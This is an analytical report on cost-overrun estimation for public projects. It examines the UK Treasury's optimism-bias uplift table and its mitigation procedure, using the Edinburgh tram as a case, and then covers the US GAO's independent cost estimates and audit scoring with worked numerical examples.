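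An inadequate business case received 38 per cent of the points for capital overruns on conventional projects, and disputes and claims received 12 per cent. The consultants considered a business case inadequate if the sponsor had not properly defined the project's purpose or scope. This may well be the most common cause, but the scores are based on recollections, and the people who remember a project best are often those who ran it, who could blame the original brief to avoid blaming their own management.

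The form also had no heading for deliberate understatement of costs. Mott MacDonald reports evidence that several times "costs had been aimed at the figure necessary to obtain approval". An interviewee who knew of this would have had to assign the points to "other" or, more probably, to the inadequate business case. Deliberate understatement may therefore account for part of that 38 per cent, though nobody can now say how much.

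### The table of bounds

HM Treasury reproduces Mott MacDonald's recommended figures without change. All are percentages of the sponsor's estimate.

| Type | Capital cost, upper | Capital cost, lower | Works duration, upper | Works duration, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% | 39% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% | 20% | 1% |
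| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% | 54% | 10% |
| Outsourcing | 41% (operating cost) | 0% (operating cost) | none | none |

An appraiser starts with the upper bound and may move towards the lower one by showing that the sponsor has dealt with the listed causes, as the next section explains. The lower bound is the level that a well-managed project should aim for by the time the public body awards the main contract. It reflects the consultants' view of what good practice could achieve. The projects they studied did much worse, with capital costs overrunning by an average of 21 per cent even when measured from contract award.

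The upper bounds for capital cost are the averages that Mott MacDonald recorded for conventional projects, except for equipment, which it cut from 214 to 200 per cent. It changed the works-duration figures for civil engineering much more. In the data, standard projects overran by 34 per cent and non-standard ones by 15 per cent, although one would expect the reverse. The table gives 20 and 25 per cent instead. The standard group was three roads, one of which had a major environmental problem. Leaving that road out might explain the fall from 34 to 20, but not the rise from 15 to 25, which looks like a judgement.

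### An average, not a ceiling

The "upper bound" percentages are averages, so the name is misleading. Mott MacDonald chose it because procurement seemed to have improved so much that the old average was about as high as the overruns on the worst recent projects. Both Mott MacDonald and HM Treasury warn in a footnote that higher values are possible, and HM Treasury adds that a project at an earlier stage may need a larger adjustment. A reader who goes straight to the table could easily miss these warnings.

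If estimates have not improved since those projects, a sponsor who adds the full upper bound has budgeted at the mean. The chance of overrunning that budget depends on the shape of the distribution, which can be roughly reconstructed. Across all the projects with data, including private finance, the mean capital overrun was 38 per cent and the median was 19 per cent. Suppose the ratio of outturn cost to estimate follows a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long upper tail that often suits costs. The mean and median are then enough to fix the whole curve. For a project with a base estimate of £100 million, it gives these figures:

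| Budget | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|
| £100m (the base estimate) | 63% |
| £119m (the median) | 50% |
| £138m (the mean) | 39% |
| £188m | 20% |

The mean uplift leaves about a 40 per cent chance of overrun, and reducing that to 20 per cent would take an uplift of 88 per cent. The sample mixes easy and difficult projects, which lengthens the tail of the distribution. Within a single project type the spread is probably smaller, and the chance of exceeding the mean would then be closer to 50 per cent. A sponsor that applies the full upper bound should therefore expect to overrun 40 to 50 per cent of the time. A sponsor that applies less because it claims to have dealt with the risks will overrun more often unless the claim is true.

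### Mixed projects

If the parts of a scheme are physically separate, such as a new hospital wing on open land and the refurbishment of an old one, the appraiser treats them as separate projects. If they can't be separated, the appraiser weights the upper bounds by each part's share of the capital cost. The guidance gives the example of a building that is 30 per cent non-standard and 70 per cent standard:

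0.30 × 51% + 0.70 × 24% = 15.3% + 16.8% = 32.1%

The same weights give 14.5 per cent for works duration.

The example breaks the guidance's own rule, which allows a blend only when the smaller part makes up more than 35 per cent of the project. Otherwise, the larger part determines the type, so this building should count as standard and take 24 per cent. A £100 million building that is 35 per cent non-standard takes an uplift of £24 million, but one that is 36 per cent non-standard takes almost £34 million. The split is a matter of "best judgement", so near the threshold, a one-point difference in that judgement can change a sponsor's uplift by nearly £10 million.

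### The rule since February 2026

The current Green Book requires appraisers to make an explicit adjustment for optimism bias at the outset, raising the estimates of cost and time and lowering the estimates of benefits. It does not fix the size of the adjustment. HM Treasury says the size should be based on the organisation's own evidence, meaning the average gap between its past forecasts and what happened. Evidence from similar proposals by similar public bodies also counts. A body without such evidence can use the generic percentages. Some departments have their own guidance, including the Department for Transport, whose uplifts the previous section described.

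The generic percentages do not seem to have changed. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), the web page that offers the table, is dated 21 April 2013 and listed no updates as of January 2026. The update log of HM Treasury's *The Green Book and accompanying guidance* (2020), the index to the whole set, recorded no new edition of the table as of March 2026, when its latest entry was from August 2025. The text is older than its web page, since Flyvbjerg cited it in 2004 as a 2003 Treasury document. It still directs readers to the Office of Government Commerce for advice, although that office has since closed.

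### How good is the evidence?

The projects are old. Construction of two of them, the Thames Barrier and the Dinorwig pumped-storage power station, began in the 1970s. An official who uses the table in 2026 may be correcting an estimate by the size of errors that other officials made half a century ago, under different contracts and with different estimating methods.

Some of the categories also contain very few projects. The only conventional equipment project on the list is a ship lift at the Faslane naval base in Scotland. Mott MacDonald concedes that a single project "greatly affected" the equipment average, and that project may have been the whole category. Since the category includes software, a hospital trust with no data of its own would triple its estimate for a new records system on the basis of the ship lift. The Department for Transport's uplift for IT at the same stage is 50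 per cent and comes from a reference class of more than 5,000 projects.

The attribution of causes has the same weakness. Four of the six largest causes in Mott MacDonald's overall ranking rank that high because of their scores in the equipment category. In the recorded data, an inadequate business case explains 58 per cent of the equipment overrun, and technology and innovation explain none of it. The guidance attributes 18 per cent to the business case, 18 per cent to technology and 17 per cent to innovation. Those figures are more believable for a typical equipment project, but they cannot have come from the one equipment project on the list.

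The review had hardly any evidence on operating costs or benefits. Its summary gives a 41 per cent overrun in operating costs for conventional projects, but this figure comes from one outsourcing contract, between the Inland Revenue and the computer company EDS. Outsourcing was the only category with any data. The average shortfall in benefits was 2 per cent, but many business cases had never stated the benefits clearly and most projects had no review afterwards, so the consultants often relied on an interviewee's opinion. They declined to recommend percentages for benefits, or for operating costs outside outsourcing. HM Treasury tells appraisers without other evidence to work out how far benefits could fall, or operating costs rise, before the project stopped being worthwhile. This is useful, but it doesn't correct the estimate, which appraisers must now do under the Green Book.

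Most other studies at the time found smaller overruns. Researchers at the University of Bath found a median of 6 per cent in 60 projects, against Mott MacDonald's 19 per cent, though most of the Bath estimates included contingency. Returns to the Treasury's own procurement unit for 1994–95 showed a mean overrun of 12 per cent on 807 projects, down from 38 per cent four years earlier. Overruns averaged 19 per cent in a set of 283 projects worth at least £10 million. The exception was a study of projects with an average cost above £100 million, which found an overrun of 37 per cent even when measured from the full business case.

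Size may explain much of the difference. The 807 projects cost £10.9 million on average, and in the set of 283, overruns rose with project size. Mott MacDonald found no such link among its own projects and expected small projects to overrun by similar percentages, but it could not check this because none of its projects cost less than £40 million. The table probably overcorrects small, ordinary schemes.

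For transport, the generic figures are too high for some types of project and perhaps too low for others. The department's uplift for roads at the outline case is 23 per cent, about half the 44 per cent for standard civil engineering. Its uplift for buildings is 48 per cent, twice the figure for standard buildings. The department's reference classes are larger and more recent, and *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) is an external academic review of the work, done for the department. The classes include projects from many countries, so they are not a perfect test of the British table, but gaps this wide are a good reason to distrust it.

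### Why the Treasury keeps simple values

The Treasury's reasons can only be inferred from what it says about appraisal in general. The clearest is that some figure is better than none. The generic values are for bodies with no "more robust evidence", and the Treasury encourages departments to collect data that would make these values unnecessary. Mott MacDonald had found that records were disorganised once a project ended and that nobody reviewed the results. It recommended audits at completion, a year later and five years later.

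Effort is another consideration. HM Treasury wants the work that goes into a business case to match the proposal's scale and risk, and a council planning one small library cannot be expected to build a reference class. HM Treasury has also made simplicity a policy in itself. Its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) concluded that the guidance had become too long and complex, and promised to shorten it radically. A six-row table fits that aim better than a statistical method.

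The high starting values were also deliberate. Mott MacDonald knew that the other studies had found smaller overruns, but it used its own figures out of prudence and expected sponsors to reduce them by showing good management. This rightly puts the burden of proof on sponsors. However, prudence only weakly justifies the equipment figure, and simplicity does not justify using old data, because six rows of recent figures would be just as easy to use.

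## Reducing an uplift as risks are dealt with

HM Treasury sets out five steps by which a sponsor can earn an uplift below the upper bound:

1. Choose the project type.
2. Start with the upper bound for that type.
3. Reduce it according to how far the sponsor has dealt with each known cause of overrun.
4. Apply the remaining percentage to the capital cost and add the result to the estimate.
5. Review the adjustment and the evidence for it.

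The third step needs two numbers for each cause. One is the cause's share of the upper bound, which HM Treasury took from Mott MacDonald's study and lists for each project type. The other is a mitigation factor, from 0 if the sponsor has done nothing about the cause to 1 if it has dealt with it fully. The appraiser combines them like this:

resulting uplift = upper bound × (1 − the sum of each share × its mitigation factor)

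### The specialist hospital

HM Treasury's worked example is a specialist hospital with a base estimate of £100 million. It counts as a non-standard building, so the upper-bound uplift is 51 per cent and the hospital would cost £151 million if nobody managed the risks. The sponsor has worked on five causes.

| Cause | Share of upper bound | Mitigation factor | Share × factor | Cost of managing the risk |
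|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor contractor capabilities | 5% | 1.0 | 5.0% | £0 |
| Design complexity | 3% | 1.0 | 3.0% | £140,000 |
| Inadequate business case | 23% | 0.4 | 9.2% | £700,000 |
| Poor project intelligence | 6% | 1.0 | 6.0% | £10,000 |
| Site characteristics | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0% | £40,000 |
| Total | 38% | | 24.2% | £890,000 |

The resulting uplift is 51% × (1 − 0.242) = 38.7 per cent, which HM Treasury rounds to 39. The hospital's expected cost falls to £139 million, or just under £140 million once the cost of managing the risks is included. The works were originally estimated to take 28 months, and the same method reduces their expected duration after uplift from 38.9 months to 36.3.

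The sponsor would have to remove 92 per cent of the upper bound to reach the lower bound of 4 per cent by contract award, but 27 per cent of the upper bound comes from external influences such as the economy, new legislation and technology. A sponsor that dealt fully with every other risk would still have an uplift of about 14 per cent. Some external risks pass with time, and a contractor may accept others for a price, but a hospital trust would have to remove most of the external risk to justify 4 per cent.

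### How much one score matters

The business case has the largest share, so its score matters most. With the other four scores unchanged, the result varies as follows:

| Score for the business case | Resulting uplift | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 43.4% | £143.4m |
| 0.4 (HM Treasury's example) | 38.7% | £138.7m |
| 0.8 | 34.0% | £134.0m |
| 1.0 | 31.6% | £131.6m |

Each tenth of a point changes the expected cost by about £1.2 million, while moving the score for site characteristics from 0 to 1 changes it by only £0.5 million. HM Treasury chose 0.4 because the business case still needed more detail, but it gives no scale for telling 0.4 from 0.6. A sponsor who persuades the appraiser to accept 0.8 lowers the expected cost by £4.7 million without changing anything about the hospital.

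### Who checks the scores

HM Treasury says that appraisers must see "clear and tangible evidence" of mitigation before they reduce an uplift, and that someone independent should verify that evidence. It suggests gateway reviews, in which an outside team examines the project at set points from inception to operation. According to Mott MacDonald, the sponsor can commit money only as far as the next stage, and the reviewers can stop the project if they are not confident that its allowance for optimism is acceptable for its risks and stage.

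HM Treasury says officials should normally withhold approval or attach conditions, such as further research and costing, if the uplift is still high. A high uplift may be acceptable at the strategic outline case, but not normally at the full business case. This keeps half-prepared projects from going ahead, but it also gives the sponsor another reason to want high mitigation scores, because a low uplift helps to win approval as well as improving the benefit-cost ratio. The reviewers therefore have to be willing to refuse approval. In *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013), the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, lists the approval of projects "despite flaws" among the causes of over-optimism.

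### From uplift to contingency

The remaining uplift becomes part of the contingency. HM Treasury's 2026 Green Book includes the cost of preventing risks in the project's core costs. For the hospital, the core costs would be £100.9 million and the remaining uplift £38.7 million.

The hospital's managers would not normally receive the £38.7 million. HM Treasury's reason is that the government "self-insures". It pays for so many projects that it can meet their overruns from common reserves instead of giving each project its own. The organisation uses the contingency figure to estimate how much it may need in reserve. Flyvbjerg also warned in 2004 that project organisations tend to spend whatever budget is available, and that outsiders know too little to tell whether they needed to. A manager who already holds an extra £38.7 million has less reason to fight a contractor's claim for £5 million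 than one who has to ask for the money. But if nobody keeps a central reserve, the project's budget will be too small.

HM Treasury's definition of contingency also seems to count some risks twice. It adds the value of any risks that the sponsor has not prevented to the remaining uplift, but the uplift comes from past overruns, which already include the cost of such risks. The 2018 edition, quoted in Designing Buildings Wiki's *Contingency provision*, added measured risk to the optimism-bias adjustment too.

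### A reduction in practice

According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's (2018) *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, the tram's planners reduced its uplift in 2005 by classing it as standard civil engineering, with an upper bound of 44 per cent, instead of non-standard, with 66 per cent. The planners argued that the non-standard projects in Mott MacDonald's data did not reflect 40 years of building light rail in Britain, although the standard group consisted of three roads.

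The planners then cut the uplift from 44 to 24 per cent, citing "progress to varying degrees" in managing 237 identified risks. This implied that they had dealt with 45 per cent of the causes of overrun. The same proportional cut to the non-standard upper bound would have left an uplift of 36 per cent. In 2006 they expected optimism bias to be "near 0%" by contract award because of their procurement strategy. The final business case in 2007 had no separate uplift, only a 15 per cent allowance for risk, which the planners presented as a P90. The tram's cost overran by 52 per cent in real terms.

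The engineering firm Arup warned that the tram's planners had averaged their mitigation factors, which had probably made the uplift too low. In the hospital example, the five scores average 0.88 because four are good, even though the score for the business case is poor. Applying 0.88 to all five causes would reduce the expected cost by a further £4.7 million. Transport Scotland, the government agency funding most of the tram, called a 12 per cent risk allowance optimistic for a rail project, but it had also agreed that a P90 allowance could replace the uplift. The tram's backers replied that their procurement approach had changed the risks, and the final allowance was only three percentage points higher.

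The 52 per cent overrun does not by itself prove that 24 per cent was unreasonable, because many projects will exceed even a well-chosen average. Flyvbjerg is also not a neutral judge of this method, because he helped to develop the main alternative. But he and Budzier thought the planners had treated risk much as other projects did at the time, which suggests that the tram was not unusual. For the first phase of the high-speed railway HS2, the Department for Transport went further and replaced percentage uplifts with risk assessments based on outturn costs and detailed risk registers.

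### Do higher scores mean smaller overruns?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of mitigation scores with the overruns that followed, but the transport data provide an indirect test. The full business case normally comes shortly before the contract, so if preparation removed risk as fast as the Treasury's bounds imply, overruns measured from that stage would be close to the lower bound. However, the department's rail uplift is still 30 per cent at the full business case, only three percentage points lower than at the outline case.

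The department's older rail guidance was much more optimistic. Its uplifts, which Flyvbjerg and Budzier reproduce, fell from 66 per cent at project definition to 6 per cent at detailed design. The 6 per cent was added to a separate allowance for measured risks, so it isn't directly comparable with the newer 30 per cent. But that allowance would have had to average about 23 per cent to make up the difference, and Edinburgh's was 15 per cent even at its supposed P90.

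One likely explanation is that sponsors can get credit for a plan before anyone knows whether it will work. In HM Treasury's own example, the hospital gets full marks for contractors because the sponsor intends to consider only firms that have built such hospitals before, and full marks for the site although an inspection and a limited investigation are still to come. Edinburgh's planners had a register of 237 risks, but as Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out, only construction could show whether they had prevented them.

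The method also assumes that every overrun comes from a risk that somebody failed to manage. Mott MacDonald treats a low overrun as evidence of good risk management, which ignores luck. A sponsor that deliberately understated the cost could still score 1.0 for its site, design and contractors.

### Shares from a few old projects

The shares of the upper bound are another weak point. Mott MacDonald says measuring them involved "a large degree of best judgement", and its sample had only seven non-standard buildings. If one interviewee had blamed the economy instead of the business case for half of an overrun, the average share for the business case would have fallen by about seven percentage points. In the hospital example, that would add about £1.5 million to the expected cost. This is less than the effect of changing the business-case score by 0.2, so for a project like this, errors in the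 shares probably matter less than generous scoring.

For standard civil engineering, the shares are much less reliable. Environmental impact accounts for 22 per cent of the cost uplift and 46 per cent of the duration uplift, largely because of the one road with a major environmental problem. The sponsor of a road with no such problem could therefore remove nearly half of the duration uplift without managing the project any better than usual. Causes that did not affect the sampled projects have no share. Funding trouble, for example, has no share of the cost uplift for non-standard buildings, so a hospital with uncertain funding starts from the same 51 per cent uplift as one with secure funding.

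### The case for letting sponsors earn a reduction

A fixed uplift can penalise careful sponsors. Suppose the hospital trust spends £890,000 on managing risks and includes it in its base estimate. With a fixed uplift of 51 per cent, its expected cost rises from £151 million to £152.3 million, so the trust looks worse than if it had done nothing. Under HM Treasury's procedure, the expected cost falls by £11 million instead. The procedure also directs the sponsor's attention to past causes of overruns while surveys and a clearer brief are still cheap. Mott MacDonald reports that projects whose teams put in more effort early tended to have smaller overruns, though it illustrates this with a sketch and gives no figures.

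The incentive is useful only if reviewers can tell whether a sponsor has reduced a risk or just documented it. In 2004 Flyvbjerg proposed a stricter test. He would generally lower uplifts only after audits of finished projects showed that estimates had improved. He allowed an exception for a project whose budget already reflected an advanced risk analysis, but he wanted evidence of that, such as a higher cost per mile than similar roads or railways. Requiring this evidence is a good test because the sponsor has to add money to the base estimate, which makes the project look more expensive, and cannot pass by writing a longer risk register.

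For projects already under way, Flyvbjerg suggested reducing the uplift in proportion to spending, without using scores. A project that has spent 30 per cent of its budget would keep 70 per cent of its uplift. This assumes that risk falls evenly with spending, which is doubtful for a railway whose signalling is tested last. The rule prevents the sponsor from arguing for a smaller uplift, but it also means that preventing a risk does not reduce the uplift.

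## How an independent cost estimate is made and audited

In an independent cost estimate, a second team prices the whole project again, which takes far more work than applying an uplift. The *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) describes that work in detail. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote the guide for both the people who make estimates and the auditors who check them.

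### What makes an estimate independent

GAO's basic test of independence is whether the sponsor can influence the estimators. A consultant hired by the sponsor may be too ready to believe that the project will succeed. An estimating office elsewhere in the same department is safer, though less so if its head and the project's manager report to the same official. Independent teams usually work for an organisation above the sponsor. US law requires independent estimates for the Pentagon's major programmes.

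According to GAO, estimators who are further removed from a project's sponsor tend to produce higher estimates. GAO attributes this to their objectivity, but they also know less about the project, and a high estimate can be wrong too. Independent estimates would have stronger support if they came closer to the final cost. GAO says they do on defence programmes, but gives no figures with the claim.

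GAO expects an independent team to use different methods from the sponsor's and, where possible, different data. The team still depends on the sponsor for information. It works from the same project description, and it needs the contractors' cost reports and the sponsor's calculations to explain why its estimate differs from the sponsor's. If the team has no power to demand these, the sponsor can withhold anything that would raise the independent estimate.

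GAO's definition leaves open whether the team may see the sponsor's total before finishing its own estimate. It would be safer if the team didn't, because an estimator who knows that the sponsor expects $100 million may recheck her work if she gets $140 million, but not if she gets $105 million. The two sides don't need to compare totals until both have finished, although the sponsor's figure may already be in a published budget.

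### Full estimates and lighter reviews

Agencies also commission cheaper reviews. Their names for them vary, but the main kinds are these:

| Review | What the reviewers do | Do they produce their own figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Check that the file contains the calculations, sources and approvals it should | No |
| Sufficiency review | Judge whether the sponsor's scope, methods, data and allowance for risk are good enough to support its figure | Usually not |
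| Parametric cross-check | Recalculate the total, or a large part of it, from a few characteristics such as weight | Yes, a rough one |
| Full independent estimate | Price the whole project again, usually including operation and disposal | Yes |

A full estimate usually needs a large team and may take many months. GAO's nearest equivalent to a sufficiency review is the "independent cost assessment", which a small group can do. The group's members are usually outside the sponsor's chain of command, but they don't have to be.

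Some reviewers re-estimate only the expensive or risky items and copy the sponsor's figures for the rest. Suppose they re-estimate $60 million of a $100 million project and find that this portion will cost 20 per cent more. Their total is $112 million, but if the sponsor made the same error throughout, the right figure is $120 million. Readers therefore need to know how much of the total the reviewers tested.

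### From the design to a base estimate

GAO divides the work into 12 steps. The estimators first settle the purpose of the estimate and plan how to make it. They then need a technical baseline, a single agreed description of the project's design, schedule and purchasing strategy. From this they draw up a work breakdown structure, which lists the product's parts and the smaller parts within them. The list for a drone, for example, includes its airframe, engine and software, with separate entries for work such as testing and training. Giving every cost one place on the list makes it easier to spot costs that have been left out or counted twice. The estimators also write down their assumptions, such as the inflation rate.

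The estimators then collect the actual costs of earlier projects and convert them to the same year's prices. These records can show that an assumption is too optimistic. For its second Ford-class aircraft carrier, the US Navy assumed a cut in labour hours that had no precedent in 50 years of carrier building, and it negotiated 18 per cent fewer hours than the first ship had needed. Two independent reviews in 2015 found the Navy's estimate optimistic.

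For each part of the project, the estimators choose a method. GAO compares three, with these examples:

| Method | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Adjust the cost of one similar item | An engine with 12,000 lb of thrust cost $5.2m, so one with 16,000 lb should cost $6.9m | Relies on one past case and, here, on cost rising in proportion to thrust |
| Engineering build-up | Add up the labour and materials for every part | A similar part took 2,000 hours; × 1.2 for past variance and × 1.48 for support labour gives 3,552 hours | Slow, needs a detailed design, and can miss parts |
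| Parametric | Fit an equation to many past projects | The workstation equation below | Needs consistent data and is unreliable outside their range |

Independent teams seldom know enough about a project's daily work to make a full bottom-up estimate, so they rely more on analogies and parametric equations. This can help by bringing in some of the outside view. Unlike reference-class forecasting, a parametric estimate needs only the costs of past projects, so it works even if nobody kept the old estimates.

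In 2004, both the US Air Force and the Pentagon's independent estimators used weight to predict the cost of a new communications satellite. The Air Force expected it to have ten times the capacity of the previous satellite at half the weight, and estimated a cost of about $6 billion. The independent estimators found that past satellites had become either lighter or more capable, but never both, and estimated $8.7 billion. The officials deciding on production relied on the Air Force's figure.

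### A small parametric example

GAO's example of a parametric estimate is the cost of setting up a site with computer workstations. It comes from 11 earlier sites with between 7 and 47 workstations:

cost = $82,800 + ($26,500 × number of workstations)

A site with 40 workstations should cost $1,142,800. GAO says estimators should always give the error statistics with such an equation, but leaves them out of its example, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that actual costs scatter around the line with a standard error of $100,000, and that the 11 sites were evenly spaced, with 7, 11, 15 workstations and so on. The range that has an 80 per cent chance of containing the new site's cost is

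estimate ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ S)

where s is the standard error, n is the number of past sites, x is the number of workstations at the new site and x̄ is the average at the past sites. S is the sum of the squared differences between each past site's workstations and that average. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and is larger for small samples. For 11 sites and an 80 per cent range it is 1.383, so the calculation is

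$1,142,800 ± 1.383 × $100,000 × √(1 + 1/11 + 13² ÷ 1,760) = $1,142,800 ± $150,700

The range is about $0.99 million to $1.29 million. A sponsor's figure of $1.05 million falls within it, so this check gives no reason to reject that figure. If the sponsor's figure is $0.90 million, the equation implies only about a 3 per cent chance of the site costing so little, and the reviewers should ask why it would be so cheap.

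The range covers the variation between sites but assumes the number of workstations is correct. If the site needs 46, the estimate rises to $1.30 million, just above the top of the range. The equation would also be unreliable for a site with 200 workstations, because the data don't cover costs at that size.

### Sensitivity and risk

In a sensitivity analysis, estimators change one input at a time to see which affect the total most. GAO wants the high and low values for each input to be realistic and based on evidence, and does not accept an arbitrary plus or minus 10 per cent.

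A risk analysis varies many inputs at once, usually by Monte Carlo simulation. NASA simulates cost and schedule together. GAO illustrates two methods of risk analysis with a hypothetical order for 32 drones that has a base estimate of $2.47 billion. In the three-point method, experts give a minimum, most likely and maximum cost for each part. In the risk-driver method, they list specific risks, with the probability of each and its effect on cost. One risk in GAO's example is an 80 per cent chance that materials will arrive late or defective, which can add up to 30 per cent to the cost of the parts affected.

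| | Three-point method | Risk-driver method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying within $2.47bn | about 15% | about 1% |
| P80 | $2.79bn | $3.08bn |

The base estimate is so unlikely to be enough because it adds up the most likely cost of each part, and the parts can go over by more than they can go under. The software for each drone could cost $17 million more than its most likely cost, but only about $3 million less. The two P80s for the same drones differ by $290 million, so the result of an independent team's simulation also depends heavily on the team's choices. GAO warns that the ranges experts give usually cover only 60 to 85 per cent of possible outcomes, so an independent team that interviews the sponsor's engineers and uses their ranges unchanged will probably understate the risk too.

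### Reconciliation and updating

After both estimates are complete, the two teams reconcile them. They check that they priced the same project under the same assumptions, find the causes of any remaining difference, and write an explanation for the decision-maker. If the sponsor estimates $100 million and the independent team $130 million, they might trace $12 million of the gap to testing that the sponsor left out and $18 million to different estimates of labour hours. The decision-maker can then ask for evidence on labour hours instead of choosing between two totals.

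Reconciling an independent estimate with the programme's own is difficult if the design keeps changing. When GAO audited the Coast Guard's plan for new polar icebreakers in 2018, it found that the independent estimate used an earlier version of the ship. The two teams had met twice, but because the programme was moving so quickly, they did not reconcile their figures again after the designers changed details such as the weight of the propulsion system.

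Reconciling the two estimates is also difficult if the sponsor's estimate is poor. The independent team cannot trace a difference to the sponsor's assumptions if nobody wrote them down. GAO's *Assessing the Thoroughness of an Organization's Estimating Guidance* criticises a 2010 Department of Energy order that required independent estimates for projects of $100 million or more, but none of the other 11 steps in GAO's estimating process.

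The last step is to replace estimates with actual costs as the work proceeds, and to record why they differ.

### How GAO scores an estimate

GAO's auditors review the agency's estimate rather than make a second one. They ask for the agency's documents and its working cost model, interview the staff, and judge the estimate against 18 practices in four groups. *GAO Cost Guide and 10 Years of Cost Estimate Assessments* (Wilder and Leotta, 2024) gives the average scores for audits from 2014 to 2023.

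| Characteristic | What auditors look for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | All life-cycle costs, a technical baseline, a work breakdown structure, written assumptions | 3.5 |
| Well documented | Source data, a method others can repeat, consistency with the baseline, management approval | 3.1 |
| Accurate | Correct inflation, historical data, suitable methods, few mistakes, regular updates, explained variances | 3.0 |
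| Credible | Sensitivity analysis, risk analysis, cross-checks, an independent estimate | 2.3 |

The auditors score each practice from 1 (not met) to 5 (fully met), and the score for a characteristic is the average of its practices' scores. In one example, scores of 4, 3, 5 and 2 average 3.5, which counts as "substantially met". GAO calls an estimate reliable only if all four characteristics are at least substantially met. The agency can comment on a draft, and the auditors may raise a score if the agency supplies more evidence.

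"Accurate" here means that the auditors found the data and arithmetic sound, so an accurate estimate could still be far below the project's final cost. Averaging also lets high scores offset low ones. An estimate with full marks for sensitivity analysis, risk analysis and cross-checks but no independent estimate would average 4 for credibility, so GAO could call it reliable even though nobody outside the sponsor had priced the project.

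Only six (7 per cent) of the 88 estimates that GAO assessed on all four characteristics were reliable. Another 18 failed on a single characteristic, which in 15 cases was credibility. GAO (2011) had already rated credibility lowest in a summary of audits at four departments. Leotta (2019) suggests that weak internal controls are one cause of low credibility, since many agencies have no central estimating office or nobody to make an independent estimate. The pass rate probably understates the quality of federal estimates in general, because Congress requests most of these audits and often picks programmes that are risky or already in trouble.

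### Three audits

*Behind the Scenes* (Leotta, 2025) describes two audits from the 2025 financial year and one from 2023. All three found the agency's estimate unreliable.

| | Naval Reactors, 2025 | Small Business Administration, 2025 | Space Command and Control, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Partially met | Partially met | Minimally met |
| Well documented | Not assessed | Minimally met | Partially met |
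| Accurate | Not assessed | Partially met | Partially met |
| Credible | Partially met | Not met | Partially met |

Naval Reactors, which the Navy and the Department of Energy run jointly, is building a facility to handle spent fuel from warships. The facility's cost has risen by more than $2 billion. GAO examined the third revision of the estimate and found that it left out some costs and had neither a sensitivity analysis nor an independent estimate. Because a fourth revision was under way, the auditors assessed only two characteristics of a reliable estimate, but an estimate that lacks either one is unreliable. Naval Reactors accepted GAO's recommendation and planned a new estimate for about March 2025.

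The Small Business Administration's estimate was for a $19 million computer system that small firms use to apply for certification. It relied heavily on expert judgement, omitted some life-cycle costs, and had no sensitivity analysis, risk analysis or cross-checks. GAO recommended that the agency adopt procedures to make its estimates follow the guide. The agency disagreed, saying that its policy already cites the guide and that its projects must follow the policy. GAO replied that the policy mentions the guide but doesn't require anyone to follow its practices. GAO has the better argument, since the estimate was made under that policy and still missed many of those practices.

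For the Air Force's software to manage military operations in space, GAO recommended a prioritised list of the remaining work rather than a better cost estimate. It thought the lack of such a list was the underlying problem, because estimators cannot know what they are pricing without one. The Department of Defense agreed and expected to have the list by August 2025.

### Where independence runs out

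Two teams can agree because they have made the same mistake, so a small gap between their estimates can be falsely reassuring. In the workstation example, suppose that both teams accept the sponsor's figure of 40 workstations and the site later needs 46. The sponsor estimates $1.10 million and the independent team estimates $1.14 million, both well below the $1.30 million that the equation gives for the site.

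GAO makes this kind of error more likely by asking both teams to use the same technical baseline and ground rules. It has a good reason, since prices for two different ships are hard to compare, as the icebreaker shows. But as a result, an independent estimate is better at catching low prices than missing work. The satellite estimate was an exception because the independent estimators had weight records from earlier satellites and could use them to reject a technical assumption. A team could get a similar benefit on other projects by producing two totals, one for the project as the sponsor describes it and one for the project the team thinks the sponsor will end up building.

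Shared data cause the same problem. If both teams use a database that leaves out the cost of government staff, both totals will be too low. Using different equations won't correct the error if the teams fit them to the same incomplete records.

Reconciliation can also pull the independent figure towards the sponsor's, even if everyone is honest. Suppose the independent team correctly estimates $130 million, but only because $6 million of mistakes that raise the total cancel $6 million that lower it. The sponsor knows the project better and has a reason to look for the mistakes that make it seem expensive. If it points out all of those and none of the others, the team will rightly correct them, and its estimate will fall to $124 million, which is $6 million too low. To limit this, an agency can keep the independent team's first figure, show it to the decision-maker alongside the reconciled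 one, and record whether each change raised or lowered the total. The first figure is also needed to measure how far reconciliation moved the estimate.

### The evidence on overruns

GAO says that agencies unable to make reliable estimates risk cost overruns. This is plausible, but Wilder and Leotta's ten-year results can't test it because they give only scores, not final costs. Even with those costs, six reliable estimates would be too few for a good test. If overruns varied as much as they did for railways in Flyvbjerg's 2006 data, the average overruns for the six reliable and 82 unreliable estimates would have to differ by about 32 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Programmes already in trouble are also more likely to be audited, which makes it harder to tell whether a poor estimate caused the trouble.

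The estimated cost of a dry dock at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard quadrupled in two and a half years. According to Wilder and Leotta, the dock's cost estimate did well on three characteristics but only minimally met the one for credibility. The Navy had analysed the risks when the design was 15 per cent complete but had not updated that analysis for the final design, and it had no independent estimate. The case is at most suggestive evidence that the credibility practices matter most for overruns, because it is a single project and its cost growth was already known.

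There is better evidence that audits improve the way agencies make estimates. In 2016 GAO found that the Census Bureau's risk analysis for the 2020 census covered only $4.6 billion of an expected $12.5 billion, and that officials could not justify the 10 per cent they had added for contingency. By 2018 the bureau had substantially met GAO's standard for risk analysis. To find out whether such improvements reduce overruns, GAO would need to score a sample of estimates it had not chosen for their problems, then compare the scores with the final costs years later.

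## The Pentagon's statutory independent estimates

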